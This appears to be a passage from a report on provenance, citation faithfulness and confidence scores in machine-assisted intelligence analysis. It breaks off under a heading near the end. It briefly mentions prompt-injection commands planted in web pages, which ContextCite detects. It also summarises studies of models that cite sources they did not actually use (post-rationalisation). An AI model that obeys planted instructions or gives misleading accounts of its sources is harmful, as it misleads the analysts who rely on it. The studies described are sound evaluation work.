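Suppose a system holds three documents and answers that Tarvik and Osmere have the same director. The registry filing lists the director, a commercial database repeats the filing, and a magazine article about machine tools mentions no directors. The system gives the same answer from any subset that includes the filing or the database entry, so six of the eight possible subsets are sources, all except the article alone and the empty subset.

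Several subsets can qualify as the source because the definition requires only that the data would have been enough to produce the output. This can happen when the dataset contains duplicates or when a subset includes unnecessary data. The filing still qualifies with the article added to it, for example, and the full dataset always qualifies. Choosing the smallest subset doesn't identify a single source either, because the filing and the database entry are equally small. An analyst would cite the filing because ICD 206 calls for the most original source, but the equation doesn't rank it above the database entry.

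The definition also permits some lists that an analyst would not want. If the system calls the firms identical despite a document showing two different registration numbers, it would probably do the same without that document, so a list that omits the contrary evidence still qualifies. And if a language model learned the answer during training, even the empty subset is a source, because the documents made no difference to the answer, however relevant they are.

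### Recording provenance during processing

The most direct method is for software to write down what it does while doing it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the consortium that sets web standards, provides a common vocabulary for such records. An entity is a thing such as a file or a database entry. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. The history of one item in Osmere's file might look like this:

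- The registry filing is an entity, attributed to the person who submitted it.
- A data company's import is an activity. It used the filing and generated a database entry, which is a second entity.
- The matching run is a later activity. It used the database entry and generated the link to Tarvik. The matching software is the agent associated with the run, and it acted on behalf of the agency.

Following these relations backwards from the link leads to the filing. Developers choose how much detail to record, and the record can have its own provenance, which shows who compiled it.

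PROV has a separate relation for derivation, which means that one entity affected another. W3C illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. A log showing that the matching run read the registry therefore proves that the run had the registry's data, but not that any particular entry affected the link. A complete log is more useful for ruling sources out, because data that no step used cannot have influenced the output.

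If the record is detailed enough, an analyst can repeat the calculation, which is a stronger check. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, used PROV to store the data, cleaning steps and final formula of a simple linear regression, then obtained the same formula in a spreadsheet. They could not directly simulate more complex models this way. Calculating the score for the link between Tarvik and Osmere involves multiplying only a few factors, so an analyst could recompute it from a record that included m, u and the prior odds.

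### Inference Web and KANI

Developers were building provenance displays for intelligence analysts a decade before the PROV standard. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva (2003) described Inference Web, a system for storing and displaying how other programs reached their answers. They argued that people may need to know a source's identity, age and authority before they trust an answer, and to inspect the reasoning if a program derived the answer from other facts. Because a full chain of reasoning can be very long, they wanted software to shorten it. The project's page, hosted by RPI, lists separate kinds of record for sources, for the steps behind a conclusion and for ratings of trust.

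Stanford, IBM and Battelle used Inference Web in a system called Knowledge Associates for Novel Intelligence (KANI), with money from ARDA, which funded research for the US intelligence agencies. One of its components, the Devil's Advocate, applied rules of logic to a collection of statements to test an analyst's hypotheses. Inference Web could display each logical step, but the statements often came from programs that extracted facts from text, and the explanation did not cover how those programs had extracted them.

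Ferrucci (2004), in *Text Analysis as Formal Inference for the Purposes of Uniform Tracing*, proposed a way to trace an output back to the original words. The system would record each extraction as if it were a step in a proof. In one step, a program identifies "Bush" as a person's name. In another, it matches that person to a fuller name in a different document, or combines a person and a place into the statement that the person is located there. *Encoding extraction as inferences* (2005) compares such steps to the rules of a theorem prover. By 2006, KANI gave analysts answers with optional sources, assumptions, summaries of the explanation and justifications they could explore, according to *Knowledge-Worker Requirements for Next Generation Query Answering & Explanation Systems* (Cowell, McGuinness and colleagues, 2006).

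The comparison with a proof has limits. A valid rule of logic never leads from true statements to a false one, but extraction programs often make mistakes, and Ferrucci accepted that their steps might be unsound. He also did not try to show in detail how a program had reached its result. An analyst could see that the software had treated two names as one person and could open both documents to check, but could not see why it had done so. This is still useful because the analyst knows which step to doubt.

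### Tracing what falls when a source is withdrawn

Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, built a system that lets analysts withdraw a source and see which conclusions are no longer supported. It stores the work of several programs and people as a PROV graph and adds their judgments of confidence and likelihood. In the demonstration's fictional scenario, the conclusion is that the cargo ship *Lady Ada* was in the United States at some point. This conclusion has three derivations, one each from the ship's transponder signals, a shipping news article and a Twitter post.

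For each conclusion, the system works out every combination of sources, programs and assumptions that would be enough to support it. These combinations are called environments. Slightly simplified, the ones for the *Lady Ada* are:

1. transponder data and location inference
2. news article, name recognition and pattern inference
3. Twitter post, name recognition and pattern inference

When an analyst withdraws something, the system strikes out every environment that contains it, and the conclusion survives as long as one environment is left. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, write the rule as follows, where E(m) is the set of environments for conclusion m and N is the set of withdrawn items:

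E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

A ship can transmit a false position, so an analyst may want to withdraw the transponder data. That removes the first environment, but the other two still support the conclusion. If the analyst also withdraws name recognition, the program that picks out names in text, that removes both remaining environments and leaves the conclusion unsupported. The article and the post are separate documents, but one faulty program could have misread both, and a list of citations would not show that.

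The system also carries confidence forward through the graph. Where derivations meet, the user can choose the minimum, maximum or average of their scores. In the demonstration, one person rates a document at 0.1, and the low score spreads to everything that depends on the document, even though its publisher had a fairly high rating. None of the three options can give a conclusion more confidence than its best derivation, so agreement between independent sources never raises the score above that level. Friedman and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods to account for such agreement.

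This kind of tracing shows what the recorded conclusion depends on, but not whether the ship was in the United States, since a conclusion can be true even if it loses all its recorded support. It also assumes that every program logs its work correctly, completely and in suitable detail. The developers acknowledge that if one does not, the results become useless or misleading. They had not yet tested the display with users, and large graphs would need filtering before anyone could read them.

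### Retrieving documents before the model writes

A provenance log usually treats a language model as a single step in which documents go in and text comes out. Working out which document produced which sentence takes other methods. The commonest is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG:

1. Software divides a document collection into short passages and indexes them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program picks out the passages that seem most relevant.
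3. The system puts them in the prompt, usually with numbers, and tells the model to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model writes an answer that contains citation markers such as "[2]".

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied Command R+, a model designed to cite sources. For each question, a search program found 30 passages, a second program reordered them, and the model received the top five. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

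Retrieval shows which passages the model received. Wutschitz and colleagues note that if developers train a model on an entire collection, they can attribute an answer with certainty only to the whole collection, whereas retrieval limits attribution to the few documents in the prompt. If the search covers only documents that every user in a group may read, no other document in the collection can affect the answer. This guarantee is useful to an agency with classified files, and the list of retrieved documents helps an analyst decide who else may see the output.

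The guarantee does not cover what the model learned in its original training, which it can use without drawing on any passage. A citation marker also doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage, because a language model produces "[2]" the way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. It doesn't look up a record of which passage it relied on.

### Finding citations after the model has written

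Other systems generate the answer first. A program then breaks the answer into statements, searches for a passage that matches each one, and attaches the best result. It may also use a classifier to test whether the passage implies the statement. Some systems also give the model a set of documents before it writes, then find the citations with a second, independent search, so the cited documents may not be the ones the model was given.

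When a system searches for a source after writing a statement, the citation shows at most that a supporting document exists, not where the statement came from. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They can still be useful to an analyst, who needs evidence for a claim however the software produced it. But a search for supporting documents may miss one that contradicts the claim, and support is especially easy to find for false information that many websites have copied.

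### Removing inputs to see what changes

A more direct test of influence is to take documents away. The formal definition of a source is hard to apply literally to language models, because almost any change to the prompt shifts the probabilities of their answers a little. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the size of the shift instead. Their program explains a chosen statement as follows:

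1. It splits the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. It deletes some of them at random, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and calculates the probability p that the model would write the same statement from what is left.
3. It repeats this with other random deletions. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for 98 sentences.
4. It converts each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a formula that adds up a weight for every sentence present. The fitting method pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to zero.
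5. It reports the remaining weights as scores for how much each sentence contributed.

The example with 98 sentences was about the weather in Antarctica, and two of those sentences accounted for nearly all of the statement's probability. Deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each alone, as the formula assumes.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the program on two small language models. Deleting the sentences it scored highest reduced the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting sentences chosen by several other methods, including one based on the model's attention to each sentence. The program could also find planted instructions, such as a command in a web page to ignore everything else. When such an attack succeeded, the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is useful for analysts who give a model material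 from hostile sources.

Of the four methods, removal gives the best evidence that a particular passage influenced a particular statement. If no passage has much effect, the statement probably came from the model's training. But the method works only when the model's token probabilities are available, and it requires many extra runs.

Duplicate documents cause problems here too. Suppose the model names the director with a probability of 98% if either the filing or the database copy is present, and 2% if both are missing. Deleting either document alone leaves the probability at 98%, so testing one document at a time would suggest that neither matters. ContextCite deletes documents at random and sometimes removes both, so it gives weight to each. Its scores then show two influential sources without indicating that one is a copy of the other.

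### Supporting and faithful citations

A supporting citation points to a source that bears out the statement. A faithful citation points to a source that the system actually used to produce it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of attribution corroborative and contributive. Either can occur without the other, as four ways of citing a source for "Tarvik and Osmere have the same director" illustrate:

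| What happened | Supporting? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the director's name in the registry filing and cites the filing | Yes | Yes |
| The model remembered the name from its training and cites the filing, which agrees | Yes | No |
| The model misread an article saying that Osmere's director once worked for Tarvik, and cites the article | No | Yes |
| The model remembered the name and cites an article that only mentions both firms | No | No |

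Wallat and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, for citations that meet both conditions. Under their definition, the citation of the misread article would not be faithful. Keeping the conditions separate is more helpful to an analyst, who would need to see the misread article to understand the mistake.

Reading a cited source shows whether it supports the answer, but not whether the model used it to produce the answer (faithfulness). In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model could give the same answer and citation by taking the answer from the document, or by producing it from its training and then finding a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation.

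Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

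The model seems to have placed its citation by matching words. This does not prove that it did not use the Ledger passage the first time, and Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, concede that inserting text might itself change how the model produces its answer. Even so, a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from if four stray words can move it.

For a finished report, support matters more than faithfulness, because readers must be able to examine the evidence behind a judgment. Faithfulness becomes important when a source turns out to be false and an agency has to find every output that depended on it. If the agency searched using supporting citations, it would find some outputs that never used the source and miss others that did.

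### One telephone number in two files

A citation can be both supporting and faithful and still point to something that is not evidence. Suppose the provenance record for Osmere's file contains a step that the display leaves out. The telephone field was empty when the agency first loaded the file. Because Osmere had the same director and address as Tarvik, a data-cleaning program treated them as one firm and filled the gap with Tarvik's number. Months later, the matching software compared the files and found that the telephone numbers agreed.

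They would have agreed whether or not the firms were the same. In the linkage formula, m and u are therefore both 1 for this field, and its factor drops from 800 to 1. The other factors stay as they were:

(1/100,000) × 95 × 70 = 0.0665

Odds of 0.0665 to 1 are a probability of about 6% (0.0665/1.0665). The link goes from "almost certain" to "very unlikely" on the American scale because of one copied number. The probability would fall further if a company agent accounted for the shared director and address.

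The citation to Osmere's file passes every check except a trace of the telephone number's history, which shows that the number came from Tarvik's file. An analyst who opened Osmere's file would find the number there, so the citation is supporting. The software used the number, so the citation is also faithful. A removal test would confirm that the number contributed more than any other field.

This is circular reporting, in which information returns to where it started and looks like confirmation. The first program labelled the firms as the same on a guess, and that guess produced the match that later seemed to prove it. People also do this, for example when one agency passes a rumour to another, a journalist hears it from the second agency and publishes it, and the first agency then cites the newspaper as independent support.

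Counting citations makes the problem worse. Suppose instead that Osmere's number is genuine and comes from one filing, which three databases have copied. With the same prior odds and no other evidence, one telephone match gives a probability of only 0.8%. The other two databases add no evidence about the match because they copied the same filing. Software that treated them as independent sources would multiply the odds by 800 again for each one, raising the probability to 86% and then to 99.98%.

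An analyst should count independent origins instead, by following each citation back until the paths meet or end. In a system like the one that traced the *Lady Ada*, the filing would appear in the environments of all three database entries, and withdrawing the filing would remove all three. This works only if somebody recorded the copying, which a commercial database may not have done. The analyst may then have to look for signs of copying in the entries, such as the same misspelt street or out-of-date number in all three.

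## Tests of machine scores and citations

Researchers test confidence scores by asking a system questions with known answers, and test citations by reading the documents it cites. They count the errors without involving analysts or other users. Most recent tests cover language models, so they are more informative about a machine-written summary of the Tarvik and Osmere case than about the 98% beside the link.

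### Stated confidence in leading models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model had to choose one of four options and give the probability that its choice was right. The questions were new and private, so the models could not have seen them in training. They covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

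The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875. Always stating 50% scores 0.25, however many answers are right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than if it had stated 50% confidence for every answer.

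One volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute for each question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, but had almost the same Brier score (0.105). The Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, so the volunteer must have been better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence scores 0.208, about twice the volunteer's score. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, much closer to its actual score. One person is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that a good Brier score can come mostly from knowing the answers.

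The makers have since released newer models, which may or may not be better calibrated. Flash-Lite, among the newest Google models in the test, did worse than the previous generation. More computation didn't always help either. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

The kiosk question is the closest of these to an intelligence problem with almost no evidence. The stronger models usually gave a sensible confidence of 25% on such questions, but they answered correctly more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options contained clues. However, a model that knows nothing can get the 25% figure from the number of options, and the question of whether two companies are the same comes with no such list.

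Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

### Stated confidence against other scores

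In other comparisons, no score is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three scores from one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among repeated answers correlated most strongly with being right, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence was best for deciding which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

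Every score performed poorly on 50 competition mathematics problems, where the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model gave a readable confidence number for only three, and those numbers averaged 0.92. A 90% threshold would have given an analyst little protection against wrong answers.

Developers can also get a more informative confidence score by using the probabilities of the other digits the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a program that reads the probability of each possible next digit after the model writes "0.". It treats a 9 as 0.95, a 5 as 0.55 and so on, and takes the weighted average. If the model gives 9 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the score is 0.83, although the model would most likely have written a number above 0.9. Calibration training improved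 this method's Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of question from 0.312 to 0.228, which is still only slightly better than always saying "50%".

### Citation precision and recall

Tests of citations mostly use two measures:

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Suppose a summary of Osmere's business makes ten statements that need a source. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support the statement. Precision is 75% (6/8) and recall is 60% (6/10). If the system kept only its two safest citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. A supplier who advertised only the precision would be leaving out that eight of the ten statements have no citation for a reader to check.

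*Insider Knowledge* (2026) calls precision "citation support", and other tests call it "citation accuracy". Both measures assess whether citations support the claims they are attached to, not whether the citations are faithful.

### Audits of search and research systems

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite an early study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) as evidence that such systems often cite inaccurately, sometimes pointing to irrelevant or non-existent sources. For their own audit, they put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were about contested public issues and 135 came from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A program divided each answer into statements, and a language model judged which of the listed web pages supported each statement.

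The three ordinary search engines had citation precision of 40–68%. The table shows results for five "deep research" products, which search repeatedly before writing a long report, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation precision | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
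| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Long source lists did not guarantee support. YouChat listed the most sources but never cited about two-thirds of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also worked out the smallest set of sources that would still support every supported statement, which for YouChat was only 63% of its list. This measure exposes padding, but it would also count as unnecessary a second, independent registry that an analyst would want to keep.

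The exact figures may be unreliable, because the language model's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments on 100 examples, and the program could not access about 15% of the web pages. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. The results table gives Gemini's precision as 50.3%, but the text gives it as 40.3%.

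Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research product to 94% for Claude with search. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. The tests differ in their questions, scoring rules and systems, so an agency can't compare a supplier's percentage on one test with a rival's on another.

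Invented references are now a smaller problem than real references that don't support the claims they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,863 citations by AI agents answering biomedical research questions. Only about 35, or 0.7%, were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claims. The 15.9% figure may be somewhat high because the judging model read only titles and abstracts, and the support could have been in the body of the paper. Even so, a program that checks only whether each reference exists would miss most of the errors.

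### Where the errors enter

Deep research products usually consist of several agents, which are language models with separate jobs. Some search, some take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three such systems whose code is public. They compared each agent's output with the material it had received, which let them separate the agent's own mistakes from those already in that material.

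On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent lost recall because it sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader even if the statement is correct. TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, lost recall because it often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that did not contain it, a fault far more dangerous to an analyst.

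Agents that worked from one document at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had errors 3.8% of the time, while its summaries of several search results had errors in 62% of sampled sentences. Its note-taking agent had an even higher error rate, 70.8%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. Across 50 tasks, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The recall figures have standard errors of about four percentage points, so the gain in recall is uncertain.

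The judge in this study was also a language model, and it agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. That level of agreement is enough to find a system's weakest agent, but not to certify a particular report.

### Citations the model may not have used

All these audits would accept a citation that the system added after it had chosen its answer. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for such citations, using the method that Khan and Bhuyan later applied to the Heath Ledger question. They planted short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", in other documents and asked the same questions again.

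The model repeated its original statement in roughly two-thirds of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The model was therefore far more likely to cite a document containing the planted phrases when the document was on the right subject.

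Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but their experiment cannot establish that. It measured how often a planted phrase led to a citation, and the rate for ordinary citations could be quite different. The test covered a single 2024 model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is today.

### Scoring a whole report

A report can have perfect citations and still leave out what the reader most needs. ARGUE, a framework from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), scores omissions as well. People first decide what a good report should contain and write it down as "nuggets", which are questions paired with acceptable answers. Systems then write their reports, and assessors or a program score them sentence by sentence. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) explains that eight yes-or-no judgments feed into two main scores:

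- Nugget recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers.
- Sentence precision is the share of sentences that their citations support.

For Tarvik and Osmere, one nugget might be whether the firms have the same registration number. A report that cited the three matching fields correctly but omitted the different registration numbers would lose marks for nugget recall, though not in any of the citation audits above.

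ARGUE is the basis for report-writing tests at TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. After a 2024 pilot, described in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), the work moved to a new track, RAGTIME. Systems in this track search about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, then write a report in English with citations (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). Each request describes the person asking, the problem and a length limit. In one, an archaeologist preparing an expedition asks for the theories about how Machu Picchu was built.

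The task is close to an analyst's job of answering a customer's question from a mass of foreign-language reporting. NIST's assessors read the articles, wrote questions called nuggets, and checked the reports of up to 2,000 characters against them. They completed this for 34 requests, with an average of 16 nuggets each. A nugget counted only if the sentence that answered it also had proper support.

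The table shows four of the multilingual entries. Human judges scored the first highest for sentence support and the third highest for nuggets. "Automatic" means the score from Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses a language model as the judge.

| Entry | Nuggets covered (human) | Sentences supported (human) | Sentences supported (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Language Technology Center of Excellence | 17.8% | 64.3% | 93.4% |
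| Organisers' baseline | 22.7% | 55.0% | 77.1% |
| Laboratory for Analytic Sciences | 23.2% | 31.2% | 73.2% |
| IDA Center for Computing Sciences | 12.7% | 46.9% | 64.6% |

No entry covered more than a quarter of the nuggets. The limit of 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, accounts for part of this, since automatic nugget scores were higher when systems could write 10,000 characters. But longer reports tended to contain more unsupported sentences.

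Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores support that conclusion much better than the human scores. The program and the assessors ranked the systems fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for sentence support, but the program gave far higher scores. An agency could use the program to choose between two products, but not to estimate how many sentences in a report will have good citations.

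The human scores may be too low. Because of an error in assigning the work, people made only 17,071 of the 25,032 judgments about citations, and a language model made the rest. The model's judgments were strict, and the resulting scores were almost the same as if every missing judgment had been "not supported".

The scoring rule is also strict, because each document cited for a sentence must fully support it on its own. "Tarvik and Osmere have the same telephone number" would fail if it cited one filing for each company, since neither filing contains both facts. ICD 206 permits such a pair of citations if the text explains how they fit together. Combining sources this way is a large part of intelligence analysis, so the rule could penalise some of the most useful sentences.

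### How far the material resembles intelligence

Two of the entrants in the table, the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences and the IDA Center for Computing Sciences, also work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on retrieval systems for analysts. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal *The Next Wave*, describes their tests on an earlier TREC collection. The 120 questions included some unrelated to intelligence work, such as "dog age by teeth" and the cost of funerals in Australia.

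Their results are relevant to how an agency should test its own software. When a language model compared two summaries, it tended to choose whichever came first, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same summary won both times. By that rule, GPT-4o chose summaries based on a search by meaning for 56 questions and summaries based on a keyword search for 22, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o's judgments suggest that better retrieval improved the summaries, but many of TREC's own scores for the written answers were not yet available.

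RAGTIME's questions are more realistic, but its documents are all public news. Classified reports may be shorter, full of code names and written for readers who already know the background, and a system's scores on news indicate little about how it would handle them. The assessors also accepted a topic only if they could find at least ten useful documents in two or more languages, while an analyst may have only one or two reports.

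Deception is a more basic problem, because these tests count a statement as supported if the cited document contains it. Before the Iraq war, almost all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A machine-written summary that cited Curveball's reports accurately could have had perfect citation precision and recall.

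### IARPA's REASON programme

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the Curveball case as a reason for a different kind of software. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted a program that would leave the writing to the analyst and comment on the draft, much as a grammar checker does. It would suggest relevant evidence the analyst had not considered, including contrary evidence, and point out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning.

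IARPA also planned a more demanding test than those at TREC, in which an independent team would establish whether the software helped analysts find valuable evidence, recognise weak reasoning and produce better reports. Citation audits can't measure this, because their judges must check every statement, while an analyst with a deadline may open one source in ten or none. A system with 95% citation precision could do more harm than one with 80% if its users stopped checking the sources.

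IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the *REASON* technology. The programme manager, Steven Rieber, was optimistic but did not guarantee success. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work could run into 2027. IARPA's *REASON* page lists the organisations that presented their ideas to the agency in 2023, but includes no test results.

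## Experiments on reading probability words and source grades

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead an analyst if the display turns it into a word or grade that the analyst understands differently. Many of these terms come from intelligence practice. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how people interpret them, though relatively few participants were working analysts.

### How people read "likely"

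Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

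Standard scales should prevent such misunderstandings, but only if readers know and apply them. After the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all the intelligence organisations that set rules on communicating probability chose standard terms, according to *Words or numbers?*, a review of the approach by Dhami and Mandel (2021).

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how people interpret probability words on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other three could also see the official ICD 203 range, one in brackets after the term, one in a box that appeared when they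 moved the mouse over the term, and one in a table behind a link.

The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the whole span the two ranges cover. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53% (10/19).

| Display | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
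| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a mouse-over box | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made much difference. Fewer than half of the participants who had the link or the box used it, and those who did averaged only 44% overlap with the link and 49% with the box.

The overlap measure gives low scores to narrow ranges, even when they fall entirely within the official one. A participant who takes "likely" to mean 65–75% scores only 40% against the official 55–80%. Participants' best estimates are a fairer guide, and when participants saw only the words, about two in five of these estimates fell outside the official range. Estimates also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for the positive terms. An analyst may therefore find "probably different firms" clearer than "unlikely to be the same firm".

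The ranges seem to help even without the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of these data, also reports another experiment in which 1,202 people recruited online read an invented intelligence assessment that used NATO's scale. Agreement with the scale was better among those who saw ranges, with or without words, than among those who saw only words.

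Analysts don't necessarily follow the official scales either. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, studied a small group of Canadian analysts, checked the results with a small British group, and concluded that the analysts' understanding of the terms did not match their organisations' scales. They built an alternative scale from the numbers that analysts associated with each term. They set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the number that was equally likely to suggest either one. Wintle and colleagues built a similar scale from the public's answers, which came closer to ICD 203. In both samples, people understood the most extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the directive assigns to them. If a display shows the 98% for Tarvik and Osmere as "almost certain", many readers will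 probably think of a lower number.

### A reliable source with an improbable report

Under the Admiralty system, analysts are supposed to grade the reliability of a source with a letter and, separately, the credibility of its information with a number. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the grades before. In one task, the captains were told that a computer fault had deleted either the letter or the number from a report, and they had to estimate the probability of each possible missing grade.

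Only ten captains answered as if the two grades were independent. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a B source would most likely have a report graded 2. This was a reasonable guess about how people use the system, because in an earlier army exercise 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each pair of grades was true. Their estimates averaged 38% for A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, and 75% for E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source. A drop of one grade in credibility reduced the estimate about as much as a drop of two grades in reliability. The captains mostly agreed on which pairs were better, but not on what the grades meant in numbers. Their estimates for "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%, as did those for "fairly reliable".

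A more recent experiment with 74 working analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, suggests that ratings depend on how the question is worded. The analysts rated E1 above A5, as the captains had, when asked how likely the information was to be accurate, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. They were about equally willing to use either. A display that labels a record "trusted" may therefore draw attention to the source's reputation and away from doubts about the record's content.

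The evidence doesn't settle whether conflicting grades also make analysts less consistent. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked small samples of analysts to judge the same pairs of grades twice, and found that their answers changed more for conflicting pairs such as A5 than for pairs that agree, such as A1. The experiment with 74 analysts used a different formula for inconsistency and found that answers were least stable when the grades agreed. The 2023 formula tends to give larger errors to estimates near the middle of the scale, where conflicting grades usually put them, while the newer formula mildly penalises extreme estimates.

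Samet wanted to replace both grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all available information, including the source's record. Twenty-one of the captains favoured a single scale and 16 did not. A single number would remove the problem of combining the grades, but it would also hide why a report scored badly. An analyst who sees 38% can't tell whether to look for a second source or to ask whether a good source has made a mistake. Samet would have kept the reliability records separately, which would help only if the analyst could open them.

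### How much accuracy rounding loses

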